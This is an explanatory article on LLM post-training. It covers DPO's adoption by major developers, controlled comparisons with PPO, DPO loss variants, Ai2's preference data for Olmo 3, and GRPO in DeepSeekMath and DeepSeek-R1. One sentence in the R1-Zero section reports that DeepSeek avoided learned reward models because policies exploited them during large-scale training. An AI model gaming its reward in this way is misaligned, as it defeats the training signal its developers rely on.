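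A month later, Ai2 copied Zephyr's settings for Tülu 2, a set of models built on Llama 2 with up to 70 billion parameters. Lambert, a co-author of both papers, wrote in the Interconnects post that the first 70-billion-parameter run succeeded, which had never happened to him before with a first attempt. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, report these results for the largest model:

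| Test | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chat, GPT-4 as judge) | 86.6 | 95.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.3 | 67.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 68.4 | 66.0 |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 53.6 | 35.8 |

After DPO, GPT-4 rated the model's chat responses higher, but the model gained little new ability. Its score on TydiQA fell, probably because the training data were mostly English. The higher chat ratings are also weaker evidence of improvement than they seem, because GPT-4 had rated the training pairs too, and answers grew about 40% longer, which GPT-4 tends to rate higher. Still, Ivison and colleagues showed that DPO stays stable at 70 billion parameters.

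### Adoption by large developers

In November 2023, Lambert had not yet heard of a company using DPO for a model it sold through an API, and he knew of at least one that had tried DPO and dropped it. In December, the French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, with an Instruct version trained with SFT and then DPO. Mistral disclosed almost nothing about the data. Nvidia also used DPO for Nemotron-4 340B, released in June 2024.

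Meta was the most important adopter, ending every post-training round of Llama 3 with DPO in 2024. It had also tried PPO and reported, without giving figures, that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. Meta's data also suited DPO because the pairs stayed fairly close to what the current model would write. Annotators compared answers from the best models of earlier rounds, and Meta trained mostly on the newest batches.

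Meta made two changes to the method. First, it excluded from the loss the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a message. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so the loss would otherwise push their probability up and down at once. Meta suspected that this conflict caused some models to repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Second, to counter the falling probability of chosen answers, Meta added an ordinary SFT term for the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2. This term penalizes the model when it lowers the DPO loss by making both answers less likely.

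Meta's learning rate was 10⁻⁵, twenty times Zephyr's, so the very low rate that unlocked DPO in 2023 was not a universal requirement.

Alibaba used DPO for Qwen2 in 2024, with a reward model that ranked the model's own answers to make new preference pairs during training. For Qwen2.5 later that year, it first used DPO in areas such as mathematics, programming and instruction following, where checks could sort the SFT model's answers into right and wrong. This produced about 150,000 pairs. It then used GRPO with a reward model for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Microsoft also used DPO for Phi-4, a small model with strong mathematics results. The blog post *Reviewing Post-Training Techniques from Recent Open LLMs* notes that the Phi-4 and Qwen2 reports contain no ablations of these techniques, so the reports don't show how much DPO contributed.

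For Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta reversed the usual order by running light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta explained that heavy SFT and DPO before reinforcement learning can constrain a model too much, which leaves it less room to explore and lowers its accuracy in reasoning, programming and mathematics. DPO had been the main optimizer for Llama 3 less than a year earlier, but Meta now used it only at the end, to fix unusual cases of poor response quality.

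### PPO ahead in controlled tests

While developers were adopting DPO, researchers who carefully compared it with PPO repeatedly found that PPO performed better. Xu and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, ran the broadest of these comparisons, using models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The difference was modest in ordinary dialogue, where GPT-4 rated the PPO model's answer better in 42% of comparisons, the DPO model's better in 30%, and the rest as ties.

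The gap was much larger in programming. The table shows the share of competition problems in CodeContests that a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved when it could submit ten of a thousand generated programs.

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT | 15.2% |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.0% |
| SFT, then repeated rounds of DPO | 3.2% |
| SFT, then PPO | 22.4% |

The model that scored zero had begun to write meaningless code, so the score looks more like the result of a collapsed run than a measure of what DPO can do. That run used pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, not the model's own attempts. But repeated rounds of DPO also fell well short of plain SFT. On another set of programming problems, repeated rounds using the model's own programs failed to improve on SFT at any model size. A test suite supplied nearly perfect labels in both cases, so noisy preferences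 can't explain the result.

In a safety experiment by Xu and colleagues, DPO's results depended heavily on how well the data matched the model. The starting model had been trained on general instructions, and after DPO on a separate safety dataset, only 55.4% of its answers were safe, compared with 99.5% for PPO. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on safe answers from that dataset, DPO reached 71.8%. With several rounds of newly generated answers, ranked by a reward model, it reached 99.9%, though its answers were still less helpful than PPO's. Many researchers recommended such "online" versions of DPO in 2024, but according to Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, these methods had not yet led to meaningfully better models.

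The same study also shows how a developer without PPO experience could easily conclude that the method doesn't work, and might avoid it. With a standard implementation and small batches, PPO cut the 34-billion-parameter model's success on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. It reached 44.4% only after the team normalized the reward signal, enlarged the batches and let the reference model slowly follow the policy.

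*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), by Ivison and several of the same colleagues, compared the two methods using the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, varying the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts one at a time. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in general tasks, while better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* reports that Nvidia had also found PPO slightly better, but points out that Nvidia's learning rate for DPO was high compared with more successful experiments. Meta later used a slightly higher rate for Llama 3, so that objection is not decisive.

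Developers of leading models kept using DPO even though it was "a hair behind" in the comparisons. Lambert's explanation is that if the algorithm is worth a point or two and the data several times that, an algorithm that needs little compute, and so allows many experiments with data, can produce the better model. In Ai2's experiments for Tülu 3, DPO used about a fourteenth of PPO's machine time. DPO also fits the software that developers already use for distributed training, and for this reason Lambert (2024) predicted in *Life after DPO* that there would be more DPO models than any other kind.

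Meta's preference for DPO over PPO may be consistent with the controlled tests. Xu and colleagues carefully tuned PPO on models of up to 34 billion parameters, while Meta was choosing a method for a 405-billion-parameter model, where PPO's extra networks are a serious burden. Programming, where PPO's lead was largest, has since become one of the main areas for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

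### DPO's retreat after DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 showed in January 2025 how much reinforcement learning on checkable problems could improve a model, and leading developers reorganized their post-training around it. In the Interconnects podcast, Timbers observes that nearly all of them dropped the DPO stage at this point. Developers who still trained on human preferences mostly used them as a reward within reinforcement learning.

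Lambert's proposed explanation is that DPO fixes flaws left by earlier training, and that leading developers now leave fewer flaws to fix. His example is Ai2's Olmo 3. Much of its SFT data came from other developers' models, largely Qwen and DeepSeek, and differed a good deal from what the Olmo base model would write. In his account, SFT on such text leaves flaws that DPO then corrects. A developer that generates SFT data with its own earlier models starts with a smaller mismatch, so DPO has less to add. Llama 4's reduction of DPO to a light final step is consistent with this explanation, but comparing both kinds of recipe with and without DPO would be a much better test.

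Timbers gives more weight to fashion, and suspects that preference tuning is now underrated. He cites Nvidia's gains with Nemotron 3 Super, but this evidence is indirect because the gains came from RLHF, not DPO.

A third reason is that developers chose DPO largely to avoid building the infrastructure for reinforcement learning, and after R1 they had to build it anyway. Once a system for sampling, scoring and updating a huge model is running, adding a preference reward takes little extra work, so developers can more easily gain the small advantage that PPO showed in the controlled tests. Lambert expected such investment to turn reinforcement learning's small lead over DPO into a lasting one.

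Some developers still used DPO in the second half of 2025. In his lecture, Lambert lists four models from that period: Hugging Face's SmolLM3, Liquid AI's LFM2, Ai2's Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, which combined DPO with a related loss. Most of these are small models or come from organizations with far fewer people than the leading laboratories. Lambert concludes that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one. The Interconnects outlines of six 2026 models (MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra, MAI-Thinking-1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5) include no DPO stage, but these are short summaries and could easily omit a brief DPO step in the training of one specialist model.

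## Changes to DPO: new loss functions and new preference data

DPO's loss is simple and easy to modify, and researchers published dozens of variants in 2023 and 2024. Only a few of the new losses were used in well-known models, and the comparisons available so far show little benefit from most of them. Changes to the preference pairs have had a clearer effect, although not all of them helped. While building Olmo 3, Ai2 switched to a stronger judge and stronger models for writing the answers, but the resulting preference data was no better than its old data.

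### Four new losses

Most of the changes concern the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' log-ratios in the DPO loss. Each log-ratio compares an answer's probability under the model being trained with its probability under the reference model.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) addresses overfitting. Most datasets contain one judgment per pair, so in the data the chosen answer always wins. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches zero, so training can push the model further and further from the reference model for the sake of pairs it already ranks correctly. IPO uses a squared error instead, which Lambert writes in the DPO lecture as:

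(gap − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5. The IPO loss is zero at that gap and rises if the gap grows further. The DPO loss at the same gap is still 0.474, and training with it would keep widening the gap.

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2024, replaces pairs of answers with single ratings, such as a thumbs-up, which a company can collect more easily than comparisons. With equal weights for good and bad answers, the loss is 1 − sigmoid(β · (log-ratio − z)) for a good answer and 1 − sigmoid(β · (z − log-ratio)) for a bad one. The baseline z estimates how far the model has moved from the reference model on average, and it takes the place of the second answer. The method is named after two psychologists who argued that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

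Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) removes both the reference model and the separate SFT stage. It adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer:

SFT loss − λ · log sigmoid(log(odds(chosen) / odds(rejected))), where odds = p / (1 − p)

Here p is an average probability per token. If p is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.2 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.25. Their ratio is 4, the sigmoid of log 4 is 0.8, and the added term is about 0.22λ. The SFT part trains the model to write the chosen answer, while the added term penalizes it for assigning the rejected one nearly as high a probability.

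Simple preference optimization (SimPO) also drops the reference model, but its main target is length. Every additional token lowers the total log-probability of a text. A 200-token answer that averages −1.0 per token has a total of −200, while a 60-token answer that averages −1.2 has a total of −72. The short answer has the higher total even though the model finds each of its tokens less likely. SimPO compares the averages, and requires the chosen answer to lead by a margin γ:

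−log sigmoid(β · [average log-probability(chosen) − average log-probability(rejected)] − γ)

*SimPO* (2024) reports that its loss did best overall on every benchmark and in every setting the paper covers, including the chat benchmark Arena-Hard. Models trained with CPO, a related loss that also uses no reference model, produced answers about 50% longer than those from SimPO-trained models.

### The changes that developers adopted

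Ai2 used length-normalized DPO for Tülu 3 after plain DPO failed to improve on the starting model. SimPO did not beat that model overall either, according to *Tülu 3* (2024). The length-normalized loss keeps the reference model and divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer:

−log sigmoid(β · [log-ratio(chosen) / length(chosen) − log-ratio(rejected) / length(rejected)])

In plain DPO, making every token of a 500-token answer 1% more probable widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers about as much as making every token of a 50-token answer 10% more probable. Dividing by length removes this advantage of long answers. It also makes the gap much smaller, so β has to be larger. For *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 used the same length-normalized loss with β = 5, which for a 50-token answer corresponds to an ordinary β of 0.1. Liquid AI also used it for LFM2.

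Ai2's result for SimPO is hard to reconcile with the claims in the SimPO paper, but the two tests used different base models, data and benchmarks. Ai2's average covers mathematics, knowledge and programming as well as chat. Ai2 adopted SimPO's length normalization but kept the reference model, which SimPO removes.

Developers also used other losses in released models. Plain DPO does not account for how much better the chosen answer is than the rejected one. Reward-aware preference optimization, which Nvidia used after DPO for Nemotron-4 340B, instead trains the gap between the two answers toward a target proportional to the difference in their reward model scores. Hugging Face used anchored preference optimization for SmolLM3. That loss controls whether each answer's probability should rise or fall, which addresses DPO's tendency to lower the probability of chosen answers. For Nemotron 3,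 Nvidia combined DPO with binary classifier optimization, which uses answers rated one at a time. Lambert says that Nvidia applied both in a single stage, on data scored by a generative reward model (a language model that writes an assessment before it gives a score).

### Do the losses differ when everything else stays the same?

A paper that introduces a loss usually tests it on its own choice of model, data and benchmarks, so nobody can rank the losses by comparing papers. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) implemented many of them in one codebase and ran about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the grade-school math problems in the GSM8K training set. The study cost roughly $700 in compute.

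Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with 20 losses, including plain DPO, using five random seeds for each. Plain DPO solved 49.8% of the GSM8K test problems on average. Eleven variants scored higher, led by ORPO at 53.9%, but none was significantly better after correcting for the 19 comparisons, which lowered the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from plain DPO, and it scored lower, at 38.2%.

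This doesn't show that the other losses are equivalent. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points is large, and its p-value of 0.013 would be significant by the usual threshold if this were the only comparison. Li writes that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect, which is hard to believe because plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

A software bug makes the spreads harder to interpret. The component that orders the training data ignored the random seed, and for 12 of the 20 loss functions, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss. Li still reports a spread in accuracy for every loss function, and it is unclear how runs with the same training loss could differ in accuracy. After fixing the bug, Li retrained SFT and four preference methods three times each. SimPO again came last, but all three IPO runs beat all three DPO runs, averaging 52.2% against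 49.1%. So the loss function may well matter for the task in the training data. It made almost no difference on three general benchmarks, where the IPO models averaged 59.26% and the DPO models 59.24%.

At 7 billion parameters the ranking changed, and SimPO went from worst to best. Li's scores for the two sizes, in percent, depend heavily on how a program reads the answers. Strict matching requires the expected format, while flexible matching looks for a number more loosely. The smaller model's scores come from runs before the bug fix.

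| Method | 1.5 billion, strict | 1.5 billion, flexible | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

With flexible matching, SimPO ranks only fourth of five on the larger model, so much of its rise comes from formatting. The flexible score is also an imperfect measure of reasoning. SimPO's strict score can exceed its flexible score only if flexible matching extracted a wrong number from answers where strict matching found the right one. Under both scoring methods, though, SFT falls from first to last and DPO moves ahead of IPO and KTO.

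The 7-billion-parameter runs also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, while the 1.5-billion-parameter runs updated all the weights. Li compared the two approaches at 3 billion parameters and found little difference, but didn't have the hardware for full fine-tuning at 7 billion.

SimPO's poor results on small models may partly reflect its settings. Li used β = 0.1 and three passes over the data. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that this combination makes SimPO collapse, and uses β = 2.5 and one pass instead. The collapse may be because, at β = 0.1, the loss pushes almost as hard on pairs the model already ranks correctly as on pairs it gets wrong. Under SimPO's formula, with Li's margin of γ = 0.5, the chosen answer's typical token must be about 150 times as probable as the rejected answer's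 to clear the margin (a lead of 5 nats per token). With β = 2.5, it only has to be 1.2 times as probable. But SimPO scored well at 7 billion parameters with the same β as Li's, so this setting can't be the whole explanation.

Li left most variants at default settings and used one model family. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher et al., 2025) compared 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs across different tasks, rewards and hyperparameters, so it addresses tuning much better. But it used a single scale and, as Li points out, could not show whether the ranking changes with model size. Neither study gives much direct guidance to a developer choosing a loss for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

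### Learning from the gap between two answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality between the two answers in a preference pair matters more than the quality of the chosen answer, which is the usual target for improvement. On their account, a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak answer to an even weaker one, even when SFT on the weak answer would make the model worse.

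Their clearest example uses GSM8K. They started with the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after SFT, which solved 76.0% of the problems. Llama 3.2 3B, which solves 75.7%, wrote the chosen answers, and Llama 3.2 1B, which solves 44.4%, wrote the rejected ones. SFT on the 3B model's answers lowered the Tülu model's score to 70.3%, according to *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026), a talk about taking the idea into Olmo 3. DPO on the pairs instead raised the score to 81.5%.

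The 3B model is barely weaker than the student on this test, so another of the team's experiments is more convincing. In it, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which solves 66.2% of the problems, wrote the chosen answers and a 0.5B model wrote the rejected ones, and the student still improved to 79.8%.

A toy experiment tested the direction of a preference separately from the quality of the examples, by counting bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally wrote 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading, even though both answers in each pair had fewer headings than the model normally wrote. Reversing the pairs reduced the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. The method can also overshoot, as it did here, because the pairs set no upper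 limit on the number of headings.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each classifier is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the cosine α between its direction and the correct one. On average, an update moves the student along the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker teacher's, with both directions scaled to length 1. The part of that move that points the right way is:

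α(stronger) − α(weaker)

This is positive however bad both teachers are. A teacher with 70% accuracy has α = 0.59 and one with 60% has α = 0.31, so the useful part of the move is the difference, 0.28. The rest comes from the teachers' errors, which rarely align with the student's own when there are many dimensions. For a student with 80% accuracy, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. The guarantee covers only a limited amount of training, after which the student can start to fit the teachers' errors.

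Geng and colleagues tested whether weak pairs could replace Ai2's preference data for Tülu 3. Ai2 had collected answers from 22 models and scored them with GPT-4o, and the scoring alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They assumed the larger model's answer was better instead of using a judge. In a later check, GPT-4o's judgments matched this assumption 80.5% of the time. The student model's score across 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4 with the weak pairs and to 63.0 with Ai2's original data. The weak pairs also worked with SimPO, though the score was about a point lower.

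Calling Qwen 2.5 3B "weak" needs qualifying. It averages 57.5 on the same benchmarks, about level with the student, but it is far better at mathematics, scoring 63.1 against the student's 31.2 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The student's 11-point gain on MATH may therefore include some ordinary learning from a better model. This is less of a concern for GSM8K, where the 1.5B model was weaker and the student still gained.

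Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55, then leveled off. Improving the chosen answers helped until they were about as good as the student's own, and helped much less after that. The student got worse when the 72B model's answers were chosen over the 32B or 14B model's. In both cases, training made the chosen answers less likely as well as the rejected ones. The chosen and rejected answers were both much better than what the student would write, so DPO may have been pushing it away from good behavior.

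### How Ai2 built the preference data for Olmo 3

Ai2 tried the idea for Olmo 3 Think because the model needed preference pairs with long written reasoning, and few models made their reasoning available. For Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, Ai2 had sampled answers from many models and used a strong model to judge them. For Olmo 3 Think, it instead had Qwen3 32B write every chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one, both in thinking mode, for 200,000 prompts. It filtered the chosen answers but not the rejected ones, since a bad rejected answer might provide a useful contrast.

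To test the pairs, Ai2 started from a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model. AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Training | Average of 10 tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting SFT model | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT, on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
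| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

DPO helped with mathematics and programming and hurt instruction following. Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on these tests, far above the student, so this was not another case of learning from weak answers. The result shows that the contrast between better and worse answers can teach a model something when imitation no longer helps. *Olmo 3* suggests that SFT failed because the model had already trained on better examples. If so, whether data is weak for a model depends on the model's earlier training as well as its test scores.

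Most of the gain remained after reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison, the SFT model averaged 70.1. It averaged 71.9 after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 72.7 after DPO, and 74.1 after DPO followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also recovered the loss in instruction following. When Ai2 sampled up to 32 attempts per problem, the DPO model solved more AIME problems at least once than the SFT model did, which gave reinforcement learning more successes to learn from. Each score in this comparison comes from a single evaluation run, so differences of a point or less mean little.

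For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning, Ai2 first tried to update its old approach. It replaced the judge, GPT-4o, with GPT-4.1 and used newer models to write the answers. *Olmo 3* reports how the average score on nine tests changed with the preference data:

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting SFT model) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's preference data | 55.5 |
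| Newer judge and newer models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B only | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pairs | 60.4 |

Ai2 suspects that the newer models were all so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. Deliberately making the rejected answers worse fixed much of the problem, and combining the two kinds of pairs worked better than using either alone. The five-point gain from the failed update to the final mix came entirely from the data. In Li's experiments, by contrast, differences between losses almost disappeared on general benchmarks. The two studies used different models and tests, but together they suggest that improving preference pairs helps more than changing the loss function.

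DPO also improved Ai2's larger model, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct, raising its AIME 2025 score from 8.2 to 23.3. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 57.9. According to Geng and Lambert, Hugging Face arrived at a similar data setup for SmolLM3.

### Problems in the full training pipeline

Larger models tend to write longer answers, so size-based pairs also teach a model to be wordy. In a fifth of Ai2's unfiltered pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. The judged pairs had nearly the same bias. Dividing by length in the loss wasn't enough to prevent wordiness, because the chosen answers still tended to be longer. Ai2 therefore dropped chat and multi-turn pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens.

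The filter lowered scores on mathematics tests, where longer answers help, but Ai2's staff almost always preferred the shorter answers. To Ai2's surprise, the model with shorter answers also performed better after reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model was limited to 8,000 tokens per answer during that stage, and Ai2 suspects that a more concise model used them better.

More data didn't always help. Scores for chat and logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while the AIME score was still rising. Adding more programming prompts lowered programming scores. So Ai2 tuned the size of the dataset, as it did the learning rate. Experiments with long reasoning took a lot of compute, so Ai2 tested mixes of prompts with short answers first and reused the best three for the reasoning model.

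Geng and Lambert describe other problems that the original research did not cover. Some development models identified themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Others did better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more when people used them, which Geng and Lambert attribute to length bias. At larger scale, the training loss was abnormal until the team changed how the processors communicated and split the model between them.

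The order of the stages also made it difficult to choose an SFT model. Geng and Lambert found that one SFT model could score lower than another and still be much better after DPO. In the original research, preference tuning was a single experiment with a fixed starting model. At Ai2, other people were changing the SFT model at the same time, and they could not rely on its test score to decide which version to hand on.

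## Group relative policy optimization

When reinforcement learning became central to post-training in 2025, many developers used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in February 2024 on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. It used the method for DeepSeek-R1 less than a year later, and in 2026 for DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. GRPO therefore seems to have carried over from a small experiment to the frontier. Other algorithms have achieved similar results with the same kind of reward, though, which makes it harder to say how much of R1's success came from GRPO itself.

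### One update, step by step

GRPO is a variant of PPO that judges an answer against the model's other answers to the same question, not against a value network's estimate. One update works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of G answers to a question.
2. A reward model or an automatic check gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward.
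4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the answer's advantage.
5. It raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative one, using PPO's clipped probability ratio to limit the change.

The formula for the advantage of answer i is:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose a model writes eight answers, and the two correct ones earn a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Rarer results have advantages of larger magnitude. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +2.65, and if only one is wrong, its advantage is −2.65.

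If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing and the compute spent on the answers is wasted. This happens mostly with very easy or very hard questions. Many developers therefore test questions in advance and keep those the model solves roughly 20% to 80% of the time, according to Lambert's 2026 lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*.

GRPO also moves the KL penalty. PPO, as used for InstructGPT, subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. For each token, with ref and π as its probabilities under the reference model and the policy, the term is β times:

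ref/π − log(ref/π) − 1

This is zero when the two probabilities match and positive otherwise. Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) point out in *DeepSeek-R1* that PPO's version accumulates over an answer and may therefore discourage long answers, a disadvantage when training a model to reason at length.

### What GRPO saves and what it gives up

GRPO has no value network, so it trains only the policy. If an automatic check supplies the reward, GRPO doesn't need a reward model either, which leaves two of PPO's four networks, the policy and the frozen reference model. However, GRPO needs several answers to every question.

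Dropping the value network also avoids the difficult task of predicting the final reward from a half-written answer. Guo and colleagues argue that long reasoning makes this prediction even harder, because the model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier.

The drawback is that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so if a correct answer includes a mistaken detour, training reinforces the detour too. GRPO relies on such mistakes being more common in wrong answers, so that training discourages them on average over many samples.

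### The DeepSeekMath experiment

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that they had already fine-tuned on worked solutions. They trained it on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, sampling 64 answers to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. The training questions were all in English, but scores on Chinese tests rose too, for example from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH.

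These gains were smaller than those from earlier stages. DeepSeek's starting model scored 12.5% on MATH. Further pretraining, largely on mathematical web pages, raised this to 36.2%, and SFT raised it to 46.8%. GRPO then added 4.9 points.

The experiment also differed from the way developers later used GRPO. The reward came from a learned reward model, although Shao and colleagues had trained that model on labels made by checking answers. They updated the policy only once on each batch of answers, so the probability ratio was still 1 and clipping had no effect. GRPO beat versions of rejection sampling on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but they did not compare it with PPO. The paper was therefore good evidence that GRPO works and saves memory, but it did not show that GRPO learns better than PPO.

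Shao and colleagues also found that after GRPO, the model's most common answer among K attempts was right more often, but the share of problems it solved at least once in K attempts did not rise. They concluded that GRPO had made the model more likely to give right answers it could already find, and had not improved its underlying ability.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, went through SFT and then GRPO, according to Lambert and Timbers. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped SFT and applied GRPO directly to V3's base model. The advantage formula stayed the same, but most of the setup changed:

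| | DeepSeekMath | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 671 billion (37 billion active per token) |
| Starting point | Model after SFT | Base model |
| Reward | Learned reward model | Fixed rules |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Maximum answer length | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.04 | 0.001 |

Guo and colleagues used two reward rules, one for correct answers and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. They avoided learned reward models for reasoning because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training.

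Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote over 64 answers. On the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The model's answers grew much longer, and words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

The AIME curve only partly reflects steady learning under fixed conditions. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The model also began using the word "wait" much more often after about step 8,000. Guo and colleagues present this increase as a sign that the model developed new forms of reflection by itself, but the longer limit may have contributed.

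The run took 101,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H800 chips, which DeepSeek values at $202,000. That doesn't include pretraining the base model.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English, its reasoning was hard to read, and it followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 from the same base model in four stages. The table gives Guo and colleagues' results after each stage, with R1-Zero for comparison.

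| Model | AIME 2024 | IFEval (instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after SFT on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After RL for reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After SFT on filtered answers and general data | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| After final RL on mixed tasks | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

DeepSeek used GRPO in both RL stages. The first stage used rule-based rewards, including one for keeping the reasoning in one language, and added 15 points on AIME but little on chat benchmarks. The second also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, and added 25 points on chat benchmarks and less than 2 on AIME.

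DeepSeek also relaxed the clipping in R1's first RL stage. It kept PPO's clipping formula but set the clipping parameter to 10 instead of the usual 0.2. This removed most of the clipping's effect, because the upper limit on the probability ratio rose from 1.2 to 11 and the lower limit fell from 0.8 to −9, which a ratio of probabilities can't reach. Guo and colleagues report that a low parameter value cuts off the updates for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one can make training unstable.

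### GRPO against PPO

The supplement to the later version of *DeepSeek-R1*, published in *Nature*, compares PPO and GRPO directly. Guo and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active per token, on MATH problems. With its usual settings, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but it did nearly as well after they changed only λ, from 0.95 to 1.

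PPO uses λ to balance the final reward against the value network's intermediate estimates. At λ = 0.95, the weight of the final reward shrinks by 5% with each token back from the end. *VAPO* (2025), a ByteDance paper, points out that the weight is about 0.006 after 100 tokens, so in an answer thousands of tokens long, nearly all tokens are trained on the value network's estimates. At λ = 1, the full reward reaches every token, and the advantage is the reward minus the value network's estimate. GRPO instead subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Raising λ to 1, which brought PPO's results close to GRPO's, therefore also made the two algorithms more alike.

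DeepSeek preferred GRPO because PPO needs extra tuning and a separate value network. That is a good practical reason, but it isn't evidence that GRPO produces better models. The comparison of the two methods also used a model about a fortieth of R1's size.

Open-Reasoner-Zero, a February 2025 public replication of the R1-Zero approach, supports the finding about λ. According to Lambert, it used plain PPO with λ = 1, simple rule-based rewards and no KL penalty.

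ByteDance went further and tried to repair the value network. *VAPO* reports that the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 5 on AIME 2024 when trained with plain PPO and 60.4 when trained with the repaired version. DAPO, an earlier modification of GRPO, had scored about 10 points lower than the repaired PPO on the same base model, and DeepSeek's own GRPO run on it had reached 47.0.

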